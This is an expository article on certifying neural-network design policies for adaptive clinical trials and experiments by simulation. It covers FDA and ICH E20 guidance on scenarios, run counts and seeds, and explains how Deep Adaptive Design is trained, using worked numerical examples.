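# Certifying learned experimental-design policies by simulation before deployment

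## Adaptive experiments, design policies and the case for approval by simulation

In an adaptive experiment, the experimenters use the results so far to decide what to do next, following a plan they fixed beforehand. A drug trial may stop early because the drug is plainly working. A psychologist's test may choose its next question based on the answers so far. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), defines an adaptive design as one that allows planned changes to a trial based on data accumulating from its own subjects. One of its examples is a trial of eliprodil for severe head injury, which grew from 400 to 450 patients after an interim analysis of the pooled outcomes of both groups. Another is PARADIGM-HF, a heart-failure trial with three planned interim analyses, which ended at the third because the new drug's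 advantage had crossed the stopping boundary.

Such flexibility makes errors more likely, because each extra look at the data is another opportunity to mistake chance for a real effect. For simple designs, statisticians can calculate the error rates from theory. For complicated ones they often cannot, so the sponsor (the company or institute responsible for the trial) simulates thousands of trials on a computer and counts the errors. Regulators sometimes accept these counts as grounds for letting the trial go ahead. People have normally written the rules that steer such trials. A neural network can now steer them instead, and it is an open question whether the same sort of evidence could justify its use.

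### A trial small enough to count

A simple example is a trial of a new drug against the standard treatment, in patients who either respond or do not. Each treatment group is an arm of the trial. After ten patients have entered each arm, a statistician carries out an interim analysis, meaning any examination of the data while the trial is still running. If the trial continues, another ten patients enter each arm and a second analysis ends it. At each analysis, the statistician drops an arm if its posterior probability of being best is below 5%. If one arm drops out, the trial stops and the other treatment wins. The posterior probability comes from Bayes' theorem, which combines the data with a prior, a statement of what seemed plausible before any data arrived. The prior here treats every response rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely.

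If 7 of 10 patients respond to the drug and 3 of 10 to the standard treatment, the probability that the standard treatment is actually better is 30,372/705,432, or about 4.3%, so the rule drops the standard treatment. If a fourth patient had responded to the standard treatment, the probability would be 9.9% and the trial would continue.

Suppose now that the two treatments are equally good. A win for the drug is then a Type I error, a conclusion that an effect exists when it does not. The probability of this error depends on the response rate that the two treatments share. This rate is a nuisance parameter, an unknown quantity that affects the results but is not the object of study. The first analysis has only 11 × 11 = 121 possible pairs of results, so the probability can be calculated exactly by summing over them. The drug wins falsely there 2.5% of the time if one patient in ten responds,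 5.0% if three in ten respond, and 5.8% if half do. The FDA uses "Type I error probability" for the largest such probability across all the scenarios with no effect. By that definition, the first analysis has a Type I error probability of 5.8%, well over the one-sided 2.5% that is typical in drug trials, although a sponsor who checked only the one-in-ten case would have seen nothing wrong.

The FDA gives the example of a trial that tests for success halfway through and again at the end, each time at the 2.5% level. The second test adds to the chance of a false success, so the overall chance exceeds 2.5%. If the test statistics are normally distributed, it is a little over 4%.

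Power is the probability of detecting an effect that exists. If the drug works in 70% of patients and the standard treatment in 30%, the trial picks the drug at the first analysis 61% of the time. It needs about 28 patients on average, while a trial without that early analysis would always need 40. Error probability, power, expected sample size and bias are all operating characteristics, the long-run properties of a design. Bias arises here because a trial that stops when the gap between the arms looks large will tend to overstate the gap.

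### Policies, simulators and scenarios

The 5% rule is an example of a design policy, a function that takes the data collected so far and returns the next experiment, dose or allocation. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, write the design at step t as ξₜ and its outcome as yₜ. The history hₜ₋₁ is the list of all designs and outcomes before step t, and a policy π turns it into the next design:

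ξₜ = π(hₜ₋₁)

At the first analysis of the small trial, the history amounts to a pair of response counts, and π has three possible outputs: drop the drug, drop the standard treatment, or enrol ten more patients in each arm. Rainforth and colleagues point out that defining the policy as a function of the history loses no generality, because for a given model the history contains everything relevant to the next decision.

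Testing a policy without patients requires a simulator, or world model, to supply the outcomes. This is a probability model p(y | θ, ξ) that generates an outcome y for each design ξ and each possible truth θ. A scenario is one complete set of assumptions for the simulator, such as the response rate in each arm and perhaps how fast patients enrol. In a simulated trial, the policy returns a design, the simulator draws the outcomes, and both go into the history before the policy returns the next design. This loop repeats until the trial ends. When a scenario with no effect is simulated many thousands of times, the share of runs that end in a false success estimates the Type I error probability in that scenario. The loop runs the same way whatever kind of function the policy π is, which is why the method looks transferable to neural networks.

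Rainforth and colleagues judge a policy by its expected information gain, which is the reduction in uncertainty about θ, averaged over a prior for θ. Type I error probability is instead a maximum over scenarios. A policy can therefore have a high expected information gain and a high Type I error probability if the scenarios where it errs have low prior probability.

### A written rule and a network that does the same job

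A reader of the 5% rule can work out what it will do before any trial starts. Of the 121 possible results at the first analysis, 30 lead to dropping the standard treatment, 30 to dropping the drug, and 61 to continuing. The wording alone shows that one more response to the drug can never cause the rule to drop the drug. Real trials have used rules of this kind. In PREVAIL II, a trial of the Ebola treatment ZMapp, the investigators planned to analyze the results after every two patients, take no action until each group had 12, and judge success by the posterior probability that ZMapp reduced deaths within 28 days. The FDA expects sponsors to specify the algorithm behind each adaptation before the trial begins. In its draft *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, also asks for a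 clear description of the anticipated rule.

A learned design policy has the same inputs and outputs, but a trained neural network replaces the written rule. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, often many thousands of numbers, which an optimisation procedure has adjusted over a large number of simulated experiments. One method, introduced in Foster and colleagues' *Deep Adaptive Design* (2021), trains the network before the real experiment starts, then chooses each design with a single pass through it. That speed is useful in real-time experiments with human participants, the setting of *Active Inference with People* (2026), because the heavy computation can happen beforehand, when there is little time pressure.

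In a trial as small as the one above, replacing the written rule with a network would be harmless. Anyone could run the network on all 121 possible results and compare its decisions with the rule's, and if they agreed, the first analysis would need no further checking. This check gets harder as trials grow. Yuan (2026), in *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, trained a network to choose doses in simulated phase I cancer trials, which look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. After every group of three patients, the network receives the number of patients treated at each dose and the number who had dose-limiting toxicities (side effects severe enough to count against a dose). It then raises, keeps or lowers the dose. Several established designs make the same decisions using boundaries that a sponsor can print in the trial protocol.

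The largest trials in the study have ten doses and 60 patients. With six patients on each dose, there are 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, possible toxicity records, and other allocations of patients would add more. Nobody will read a table that long, and people cannot work out the network's behaviour by reading its weights. Such a network is called an opaque policy because people can observe its behaviour only by running it.

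In simulation, Yuan's network, trained with a penalty for toxicity, led to the right dose in about 56 to 57% of trials, compared with 59 to 60% for the conventional designs. Its trials averaged 6.5 to 7 toxicities, compared with more than 8 for the conventional designs. Yuan does not claim that the network is superior, and the test scenarios came from the same distribution as the training scenarios. More important for certification, the share of correct selections ranged from about 54% to 58% when Yuan repeated the training and changed only the random seed, the number that initializes the random number generator. A certificate for such a system would have to name a specific set of weights, because the training procedure alone does not determine how well the policy performs.

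### The argument in five premises

A certificate is a documented claim that a named policy meets stated limits over a stated set of conditions, called the certified region. For the first analysis of the small trial, it might specify the 5% rule, a Type I error probability of at most 6%, and response rates from 10% to 90%. Five things must hold for simulations to support a decision to deploy.

1. The policy simulated is the policy that runs. This is false if a monitoring committee continues a trial past a binding rule to stop for futility, in which case the FDA would likely treat the trial as having failed, whatever its final result.
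2. The quantities measured are the ones that matter. This is false if the sponsor reports how often a dose-finding policy leads to the right dose and leaves out how many patients suffer toxicities on the way.
3. The estimates hold across the whole certified region, not only at the points simulated. This is false if the sponsor simulates the small trial at response rates of 10% and 90%, finds an error probability of 2.5% both times, and misses the 5.8% in the middle.
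4. The real experiment lies in that region. This is false if, as in an example of the FDA's, the simulations cover death rates of 75 to 99% on placebo and the trial then finds a rate of 50%.
5. It stays there until the experiment ends. This is false if standard care improves halfway through and control patients start to recover at a rate that no simulation covered.

The conclusion is that deployed performance, meaning long-run frequencies, will be within the stated limits. A policy with a Type I error probability of 2.5% will still occasionally favour a useless drug, so one such result would not refute the certificate, and a single trial can do little to confirm it.

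Premise 4 requires the response rate to be in the right range and the real process to satisfy the simulator's other assumptions, such as that one patient's outcome does not influence the next patient's. Misspecification is a mismatch between the simulator and the process that produces the real data. Drift is a change in the world or the policy after certification. A shift in the patient population threatens premise 5, while an update to the network's weights breaks premise 1.

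More computing can strengthen the case for premise 3, because it concerns only what the policy does inside the simulator. More computing cannot establish premises 4 and 5, which depend on facts about patients and hospitals that the simulator takes as given. The argument also needs all five premises to be true. Someone who is 95% sure of each, and whose doubts are independent, should be only about 77% sure that all five are true.

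A policy may do no harm even if its premise is false. If only 5% of patients respond to either treatment, the small trial lies outside its certified region, but its chance of a false win at the first analysis is only 0.7%. The sponsor has lost the reason to expect good performance, but new simulations might restore it.

The case for a written rule depends on all five premises as much as the case for a network does, and regulators have sometimes accepted it. Anyone who objects to certifying networks in particular therefore has to show that some premise is harder to establish for a network, or that a false premise does more damage when the policy is a network.

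## How regulators use simulation to judge an adaptive trial

Statistical theory can make simulation unnecessary for a trial with no interim analysis. The statistician divides the difference between the arms by its standard error to get a test statistic, Z. If the drug does nothing and the trial is large, Z follows a standard normal distribution, whatever the control group's response rate. A sponsor who declares success when Z exceeds 1.96 will therefore be wrong about 2.5% of the time in every no-effect scenario.

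The same theory covers a trial with an extra analysis halfway through. If Z₁ is the statistic from the first half of the patients and Z′ the statistic from the second half alone, the statistic for the whole trial is

Z₂ = (Z₁ + Z′)/√2

Because Z₁ and Z′ are independent, the overall error probability can be computed with a single integral. It is a little over 4% with a threshold of 1.96 at both analyses, and raising the threshold to about 2.18 brings it down to 2.5%.

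This approach fails when nobody can derive the test statistic's distribution. In its 2019 guidance, the FDA says this tends to happen when a design adapts several features at once or uses predictive models to decide when to analyse the data. Suppose the second analysis happens as soon as a model forecasts a good chance of success. The number of patients behind Z₂ then depends on Z₁ and on the forecasts, so the formula above no longer applies and the sponsor has to simulate instead. A learned design policy will usually need simulation too, because nobody can derive the distribution from a network's weights, although some final tests stay valid under any policy.

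### Choosing scenarios and counting errors

The sponsor begins by choosing scenarios in which the drug has no effect. It can't simulate every such scenario, because any outcome counts as "no effect" if it is the same in both arms. The FDA gives the example of a trial comparing two-year death rates in a cancer that kills half of patients within about six months. Death rates of 5% in both arms would count as no effect, and so would 50%, 99% or 99.01%.

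Medical knowledge can reduce the number of scenarios to simulate. In the example, experts might rule out a placebo death rate below 75%, based on the literature and their experience with the disease. The sponsor then simulates the trial at death rates of 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 99%, and measures the share of runs that end in a false success at each rate. If that share is below 2.5% at all six rates, the FDA says this could be sufficient evidence that the error probability is controlled for every death rate between 75 and 99%. Extending the result from six rates to the whole range is a judgement, which the FDA describes as an argument from all the simulations together that the largest error probability "likely does not exceed" the desired level.

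The small trial with the 5% rule is simple enough to check this reasoning exactly. Let a response mean surviving for two years, and take the first analysis, with ten patients in each arm. The chance that the drug wins although it does nothing is:

| Two-year death rate in both arms | Chance of a false win |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01% |
| 95% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 2.5% |
| 85% | 3.9% |
| 80% | 4.6% |
| 75% | 4.8% |
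| 50% | 5.8% |

A sponsor with a 5% limit could certify this analysis for death rates from 75% to 99%. The certificate would be correct for that range but wrong at a death rate of 50%.

For this reason the FDA wants the evaluation at the end of a trial to account for what the trial has revealed about its nuisance parameters. The simulations for the cancer trial started at a placebo death rate of 75%, so if only half of the placebo patients died, the FDA would require additional simulations. But the observed rate is only an estimate. With ten patients in the placebo arm and a true death rate of 75%, five or fewer would die about 8% of the time, so an observed rate of 50% would be weak evidence that the simulations had missed the true rate. The same observed rate among 200 patients would be overwhelming evidence. This check gives premise 4 some support from the real trial, but only for quantities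 that the trial measures well.

A mathematical proof can also reduce the number of scenarios to simulate. In the table, the chance of a false win rises as the death rate falls from 99 to 75%. A sponsor who could prove that it rises throughout that range would need to simulate only the 75% scenario. The FDA accepts arguments based on monotonicity (a quantity that only ever moves in one direction), and they can also cover the scenarios between the simulated points of a grid.

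Simulations also need to vary other assumptions. One is the speed of enrolment, which affects how many patients in the trial have no outcome yet at an interim analysis. A trial may also adapt based on an early sign, such as tumour shrinkage, but judge the drug on survival at the end. Some methods for such trials assume a particular relationship between the two, and the FDA wants sponsors who use these methods to consider how the error probability changes if that assumption is wrong.

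Trials that test several outcomes add another difficulty, because the simulator has to generate all the outcomes for each patient, and the sponsor may not know how they are correlated. Sometimes the sponsor can avoid the problem by assuming the outcomes are independent. The FDA notes that this assumption gives an upper bound on the chance of at least one false success when the trial uses the Bonferroni method to split the allowed error between outcomes. With two outcomes tested at 1.25% each, that chance is 1.25% if the outcomes always agree and 2.48% if they are independent. Strictly, it could be slightly higher if the outcomes tended to disagree, but it could never exceed 2.5%.

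### How many runs are enough

The count of false successes varies by chance from one batch of simulations to the next. If the true error probability in a scenario is p and the sponsor runs N independent trials, the share of false successes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side:

half-width = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

For p = 2.5% and N = 100,000, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval is 1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975/100,000) = 0.00097, or about 0.1 percentage points. The FDA gives the same figure for 100,000 runs and considers it sufficient in most cases. The half-width is about 0.3 points with 10,000 runs and about 1 point with 1,000, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much computing.

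The number of simulation runs can decide whether a bad design passes. If a design's true error probability is 2.6% in some scenario, slightly over the 2.5% limit, its estimate will fall below the limit by luck about 26% of the time with 10,000 runs, but only about 2% of the time with 100,000. The FDA says that 10,000 runs might be enough if the grid is especially fine and every estimate is below the desired level. Fewer runs can also suffice if the upper end of the confidence interval is below the limit. With 10,000 runs, that means at most about 220 false successes, or an estimate of 2.2%. A sponsor can therefore use fewer runs by choosing a more conservative design.

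The choice of random seed matters for the same reason. Someone who simulated the 2.6% design with five different seeds, 10,000 runs each time, and reported only the lowest estimate would get a figure below 2.5% nearly four times in five. The FDA asks for the seeds along with the simulation code so that its reviewers can verify the results. Reviewers can also run the code with their own seeds, which would expose this kind of selection. The FDA prefers a different seed for each scenario within a study. If every scenario used the same stream of random numbers, an unlucky stream could push all the estimates the same way.

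Power, expected sample size and bias need less precision, so the FDA is usually content with fewer scenarios and fewer runs for them.

The total number of simulated trials can still be large. A trial with four nuisance parameters and six values for each has 6⁴ = 1,296 scenarios, and 100,000 runs of each come to about 130 million simulated trials. If each one needed one second of Bayesian computation, a single processor would take about four years. Sponsors can spread the work over many processors, and a trained policy network chooses each design quickly, so simulating a learned policy need not take more computation than simulating a written Bayesian rule. However, a learned policy does not reduce the number of scenarios, and running any one scenario more often gives no information about the parameter values between scenarios.

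### What the ICH draft adds

The ICH devotes section 5.2 of its draft E20 guideline to simulation, and asks for more justification than the FDA did in 2019. It wants the sponsor to state the questions the simulations are meant to answer, and to compare the proposed design with others, including a benchmark that statisticians already understand well, such as a non-adaptive design or one with conventional early-stopping rules. For the small trial, a natural benchmark would be a trial that always enrols 20 patients in each arm. The comparison shows what the adaptation improves and what it makes worse. It can also reveal programming mistakes, because code that gets the wrong error rate for the benchmark is unlikely to get the right one for the adaptive design.

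ICH requires the sponsor to justify the grid's range and its fineness separately. The sponsor has to show from existing clinical knowledge that the range covers every plausible scenario, and that the points are close enough together, for example by a monotonicity argument. For a written rule, such as the 5% rule, the sponsor may be able to base that argument on the rule's wording. A network has no such wording, so its sponsor would have to find the argument elsewhere or simulate a finer grid.

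ICH also suggests looking beyond averages to the spread of results across simulated trials, including the minimum and maximum. A sponsor or an ethics committee would want to know, for example, that an adaptive design with an expected sample size of 300 might occasionally need 900 patients.

The draft also warns that, even in the simplest trials, nobody can simulate every combination of nuisance parameters consistent with no benefit. ICH therefore sees "additional uncertainty" when knowledge of the Type I error probability depends on simulation. It expects additional justification for such designs but does not specify how much would be enough. It also suggests 100,000 or more runs per scenario to estimate the Type I error probability.

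The sponsor submits a report with eleven items before the trial starts:

1. the questions that the simulations address
2. the designs and analyses compared
3. the operating characteristics measured
4. the existing knowledge behind the scenarios
5. the scenarios themselves, with a clinical justification that they cover the plausible range
6. the data-generating process and the number of runs, with reasons for both
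7. the software, and for custom software the commented code, with instructions for running it and the starting seed
8. the overall results and conclusions
9. a few individual simulated trials, described from start to finish
10. anything that limits the interpretation of the results
11. a clinical discussion of how far the results answer the original questions

Most of this would apply unchanged to a learned policy. The exception is item 7, because reviewers would need the network's weights as well as the code to reproduce the simulations. The FDA asks for readable, adequately commented code and suggests a version that runs in a widely used statistical language. A sponsor could meet that request for the program that simulates patients and calls the network, but not for the weights.

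ICH endorsed the draft of E20 in June 2025 and opened it to public consultation. Regional guidance such as the FDA's remains valid until a final guideline replaces it. ICH did not adopt E20 at its June 2026 meeting. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* lists an annex on good clinical practice as the guideline finalized there, and gives 17 and 18 November 2026 as the dates of the next meeting. ICH published a final guideline on drug stability testing on 26 November, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026). A sponsor planning a trial should check whether a final E20 has also appeared, since its requirements may differ from the draft's.

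### Simulation as proof of error control

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether simulation can prove that a trial controls its Type I error. Those who say it cannot argue that the error limit applies to every scenario in which the drug has no effect, and that a simulation examines only a finite number of these, while a mathematical proof covers them all. In their view, a simulated error rate is useful for planning, but a trial that will decide whether a drug reaches the market needs a test with a proven error rate.

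The weak point of this argument is that the proofs often rest on approximations. The theory behind Z assumes a large trial. With ten patients in each arm and the usual threshold of 1.96, it predicts a false success 2.5% of the time at every response rate. Summing over the 121 possible results shows that the actual rate is 2.1% if half of the patients respond and 1.5% if one in five does. The approximation overstates the risk here, but in other trials it can understate it. ICH lists checking a method at the planned sample size as a use for simulation when the method's theory depends on large samples. For a small trial, a careful simulation may therefore be better evidence than a theorem about very large trials.

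Neither side's argument is decisive for all designs. If two tests are similar and only one has a proof, the sponsor should choose that one, because the proof covers a whole class of scenarios that would otherwise have to be discussed. When no test with a proof exists for the design, the sponsor has to choose between simulation and a simpler trial. The FDA and ICH both allow for simulation in that case, but ICH has a stricter standard.

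Drug companies think ICH sets too high a standard for adaptive designs in general. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies and European industry groups told the European Medicines Agency (EMA) that the draft guideline seemed to require more justification for an adaptive design than for a non-adaptive one. They still welcomed the draft as a first step towards common requirements. Their complaint has some force for a trial with one interim analysis and a well-understood stopping rule, but less for a design that depends on simulation, because the gaps between simulated scenarios create doubt that a conventional trial does not have.

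In practice, the FDA judges adaptive trials case by case. Its guidance on complex innovative designs (FDA, 2020) uses the term for designs that sponsors have rarely or never used to provide the main evidence of a drug's effectiveness. Many of these designs need simulations because their operating characteristics cannot be calculated from formulas. A trial steered by a learned policy would fit this description. A pilot programme, planned to run from August 2018 to September 2022, offered sponsors of such designs extra meetings with reviewers and senior officials. One trial accepted into the programme tests several treatments for several kinds of chronic pain and pools data from the treatments' placebo groups.

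The FDA encourages sponsors to discuss the simulation plan, including the likely enrolment rate and the likely outcomes in the control group, before the main trials begin. Agreeing on the scenarios before anyone has seen the results gives the sponsor less opportunity to leave out those in which the design does badly. Reviewing simulations takes time, and in 2019 the FDA advised against using its formal 45-day procedure for agreeing on a trial's design if the design was complex and adaptive, unless the two sides had already discussed it extensively.

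### When Type I error is the wrong measure

The FDA does not require control of Type I error in every trial. The main exception is for Bayesian trials that borrow outside evidence, and the small trial shows how sharply borrowing can affect the error rate. Suppose an earlier trial of the drug found 7 responders among 10 patients, and the statistician adds those patients to the drug's prior at full weight, leaving the standard treatment's prior and the 5% rule unchanged. The drug would then win even if nobody in either arm responded. If the drug works in 70% of patients and the standard treatment in 30%, the chance of picking the drug at the first analysis rises from 61% to 69%. If both treatments work in 30% of patients, the chance of a false win for the drug rises from 5% to about 23%.

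This design is unacceptable if judged by Type I error. Its defender could reply that, after the earlier trial, the probability that the drug works in fewer than 30% of patients is only about 0.4%, so a high error rate in that scenario should count for little. This is a good reply if the earlier patients resembled the new ones and received similar care, but otherwise the 0.4% means very little. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how relevant the earlier evidence is, which simulating more trials cannot settle.

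In its 2019 guidance, the FDA said that Bayesian properties are more informative than the Type I error probability for trials of this kind. In 2020 it asked sponsors to consider suitable alternatives where Type I error does not apply, as in some Bayesian designs with borrowing. It also described success criteria based directly on posterior probabilities, such as a probability above 99% that patients respond more often to one treatment than to the other. For some Bayesian designs, the sponsor can use simulation to choose a threshold that keeps the Type I error at a set level.

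FDA's January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, covers Bayesian methods in more detail. According to its summary, the usual frequentist criteria for success may not be applicable or appropriate when the main analysis is Bayesian. Sponsors would still generally use simulation to estimate how the trial is likely to perform, but they would measure different quantities.

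ICH is more cautious about the same trials. It asks for control of false positives even when a trial borrows evidence, and for simulations in which the earlier and new data conflict. Such a simulation would uncover results like the 23% in the small trial. ICH also acknowledges that its section on Bayesian methods is "not fully harmonized", so the final version could change. The EMA is also working on the question, with a concept paper that will shape its future guidelines (Slawther, 2026, *EMA Seeks To Improve Regulatory Clarity On Bayesian Methods In Clinical Trials*).

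The exception does not cover a trial that uses Bayesian methods only to steer it and relies on a conventional test to decide whether the drug works. ICH holds the sponsor of such a trial to the same expectations as for any other adaptive design. These expectations would also apply if a learned network chose the doses or allocations in such a trial, even if the network's training relied heavily on Bayesian methods.

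The FDA may also become more flexible about the limit itself. In June 2026 it issued a revised draft guidance on what counts as substantial evidence that a drug works. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026) describes more flexibility in statistical analysis, including for p-values above the one-sided 2.5% threshold. The draft also shifts the emphasis from two adequate trials to a single trial with confirmatory evidence. A useless drug with a 2.5% chance of success in each trial will succeed in a single trial about once in 40 attempts, but in two independent trials only about once in 1,600. With a single trial, the confirmatory evidence has to provide the rest of the protection against false positives, and a simulated error rate that is slightly too low does more harm because there is no second trial to reveal the mistake.

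## How a learned design policy is trained

Training produces a learned policy by running simulated experiments and adjusting the network after each batch. Simulation therefore comes in earlier than it does for a written rule such as the 5% rule, which a statistician writes first and then simulates to find its error rates. The other methods in this section extend or modify deep adaptive design (DAD).

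DAD was a response to an older procedure that does its computing during the experiment. After each outcome, a computer updates the posterior for the unknown θ, then searches for the next design with the highest expected information gain. Both steps can be slow, and the procedure chooses each design without planning for later ones. *Deep Adaptive Design* illustrates this second problem with a line that someone must cut twice into pieces as equal as possible. If they choose the first cut without planning for the second, the best place is the middle, and the second cut then leaves pieces of a half, a quarter and a quarter. Cutting at one third and two thirds makes all three pieces equal, but the first of those cuts divides the line less evenly than a cut in the middle.

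### Scoring a whole policy

To plan ahead, DAD needs a score for the whole policy. If an experiment has T steps and ends with the history h, the expected information gain of the policy π is

I(π) = E[log p(h | θ, π) − log p(h | π)]

The expectation E averages over truths θ drawn from the prior and histories simulated under π. The first term measures how probable the history is given the truth that produced it, and the second measures how probable it is averaged over the prior. A large difference means the history is much more probable under this truth than under truths in general, so it helps identify the truth.

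Suppose that ten patients take a drug with a true response rate of 70%, and seven respond. The probability of that exact sequence of responses is 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.00222. Averaged over a prior that treats every response rate as equally likely, the probability is 1/1,320, or about 0.00076. The history is 2.9 times as probable under the truth as on average, and the information gain is log 2.9, or 1.08 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.)

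Foster and colleagues prove that I(π) equals the sum of the expected gains from the individual steps. The uncertainty left after one step is the uncertainty at the start of the next, so the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the uncertainty before and after the whole experiment. Training therefore doesn't require computing the posteriors in between, which was the computationally demanding part of the older procedure.

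The first term is easy to compute if the simulator has an explicit likelihood, a formula for the probability of each outcome, because the computer can multiply these probabilities along the history. The second term, log p(h | π), is harder because it requires an average over every possible truth. Calculus gives that average exactly in the drug example, but most models have no exact formula for it. Each simulated experiment also produces a different history, which needs its own average. Estimating each average from a few random draws doesn't fully solve the problem, because the logarithm of a noisy estimate is biased even when the estimate is unbiased.

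### Comparing the truth with alternatives

DAD replaces the exact score with a bound that a computer can calculate. Call the truth that generated the history θ₀, and draw L alternatives θ₁, …, θ_L from the prior. The score for that history is

g = log [ p(h | θ₀, π) / ( (1/(L+1)) × Σ p(h | θ_ℓ, π) ) ]

where the sum runs from ℓ = 0 to L and so includes the truth itself. In the drug example, suppose the prior supplies three alternatives, with response rates of 10%, 40% and 60%. The history has a probability of almost zero under the first, 0.00035 under the second and 0.00179 under the third. The average over all four candidates is 0.00109, which makes g equal to 0.71 nats, compared with the exact 1.08.

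The score cannot exceed log(L+1). The numerator is one of the terms in the sum, so it cannot exceed the sum, and the ratio can be at most L+1. With three alternatives, the limit is log 4, or 1.39 nats, however informative the experiment is.

On average, g is also never higher than the true information gain. The shortfall is

I(π) − E[g] = E[log( average likelihood of the L+1 candidates / p(h | π) )]

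Foster and colleagues show that the right-hand side is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, which cannot be negative. Here it compares a set of L+1 draws from the prior with a set in which one of those draws is replaced by a draw from the posterior. Intuitively, the truth usually explains the history it produced better than a random alternative does, so including it makes the denominator too large. This effect weakens as more alternatives are added, and the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/L.

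Leaving the truth out of the denominator gives an upper bound. In the drug example it is 1.13 nats, so the two scores lie on either side of the exact value. This isn't guaranteed for a single history, because both bounds hold only on average. DAD trains on the lower bound, since the upper bound can grow without limit, and uses both to evaluate the trained policy.

### One training step

Training starts with a network whose designs are no better than arbitrary, and repeats the following steps:

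1. Draw a truth θ₀ from the prior and start with an empty history.
2. Simulate an experiment of T steps, with the current network as the policy and θ₀ as the truth.
3. Draw L alternatives from the prior, compute the probability of the whole history under each candidate, and combine these into g.
4. Work out how a small change in each weight would change g, and move the weights slightly in the direction that increases it.

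The last step is harder than it sounds because changing the weights changes the first design, which changes the first outcome and everything the network receives later. Automatic differentiation software can track all these effects, provided the simulator can express each outcome as a smooth function of the truth, the design and random noise.

A yes-or-no answer does not change smoothly, so for such outcomes DAD can sum over all possible histories. There are 1,024 of these for ten questions and more than a million for twenty. Otherwise it uses the score-function estimator, which needs only random samples and makes histories with high scores more probable. Foster and colleagues trained networks both ways for ten questions and got almost the same lower bounds, 4.07 and 4.04 nats. Both approaches require continuous designs, such as a waiting time or a position, so the basic method cannot choose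 between the arms of a trial.

In practice, each update averages over many simulated experiments. For the largest problem in the paper, training made 50,000 updates with 2,000 simulated experiments each, or 100 million in all. These experiments are not a substitute for the FDA's usual 100,000 runs per scenario, even though there are far more of them. The weights changed after every update, so almost none of them used the final network, and the true parameter values were drawn from the prior instead of a chosen grid of scenarios.

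### A network that ignores order

The DAD network has two parts. An encoder E turns each pair of design and outcome into a short list of numbers, 16 in the paper's experiments. The network adds these lists together, and an emitter F turns the total into the next design:

next design = F( E(ξ₁, y₁) + … + E(ξₜ, yₜ) )

The order of addition doesn't affect the sum, so the same data in a different order always lead to the same next design. The sum also has 16 entries no matter how long the history is, so the same encoder works at every step. These networks are small by current standards. The layer sizes in the paper imply about 5,000 weights for one problem and 145,000 for another.

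Ignoring order is justified when the outcomes are independent of each other once the truth and the designs are known. The probability of a history is then a product, which is the same in any order, so the posterior and the best next design are too. In the drug example, it makes no difference which seven of the ten patients responded. The assumption fails if participants get tired or learn from earlier questions, or if each measurement depends on the one before. A network that ignores order would treat seven responses followed by three failures exactly like the reverse, and could not react to the trend. But a reviewer can at least confirm from the architecture alone that a network ignores order.

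### Three simulated experiments

Foster and colleagues tested DAD on three problems. In the first, two hidden sources in a plane emit signals that fade with the square of the distance, and the policy chooses 30 places to measure the combined signal. The second is a psychology experiment on temporal discounting, people's tendency to value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. The policy asks 20 questions of the form "Would you prefer £R today, or £100 in D days?", choosing R and D each time. In the third, known as the death process, healthy individuals become infected at an unknown rate, and the policy chooses four times at which to count the infected among 50.

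The table gives the information gain in nats, with lower and upper bounds where they differ. The fixed design is a set of designs optimised in advance, and the step-by-step method is the best-performing version of the older procedure among those with a comparable estimate.

| Problem | Fixed design | Step-by-step method | DAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source location | 8.84–8.91 | 8.78–9.06 | 10.93–12.38 |
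| Temporal discounting | 2.52 | 4.45–4.54 | 5.02–5.12 |
| Death process | 2.02 | 2.08 | 2.11 |

DAD's advantage is clearest in source location, where it gains at least 2 nats more than the fixed design, which corresponds to narrowing the sources down to a region about seven times smaller. In one example from the paper, the network measures along a spiral until it finds a strong signal, then takes several measurements close together. For the death process, the advantage over the step-by-step method is only 0.04 nats, about one standard error, so the two may be equally good. For temporal discounting, DAD also does better than two methods from the psychology literature, which gained 1.86 and 3.50 nats.

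The difference in speed is much larger. DAD made all 30 decisions for source location in 0.05 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the step-by-step method took two and a half hours. For the death process, the times were 0.005 seconds and 32 minutes.

A network trained in advance can beat a method that recomputes everything as the data arrive. This may be because the network plans ahead, but the step-by-step methods also had to approximate each posterior, and poor approximations would have made their results worse. Foster and colleagues separated these explanations using a case with one source on a line and two measurements, where they could compute the best one-step-ahead design almost exactly. That design measures first at the centre, which doesn't reveal which side the source is on. DAD's network measures first slightly to the left of centre, then always to the right of its first measurement,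 and gains more information overall. Planning therefore accounts for some of the advantage, at least in this small case.

Training scores for source location also need careful interpretation. Training used 2,000 alternatives, which cap the score at log 2,001, or 7.6 nats, well below what the policy gains. The evaluation needed 500,000 alternatives to raise the cap to 13.1 nats, and even then the two bounds for DAD are almost 1.5 nats apart.

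Sixteen networks trained separately for source location had similar average lower bounds, with a mean of 10.91 nats and a standard deviation of about 0.06. Results from individual experiments with a single network vary far more, by about 1.6 nats. The 16 networks may still choose different designs for the same history.

### Simulators without a likelihood and designs without a gradient

Many simulators can generate outcomes but have no formula for the probability of those outcomes. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (Ivanova, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method to such simulators. The adapted method, iDAD, trains a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic takes a history h and a candidate truth θ and returns a number U(h, θ), and exp(U) replaces the likelihood in the formula for g. With an ideal critic, this gives the same bound as before.

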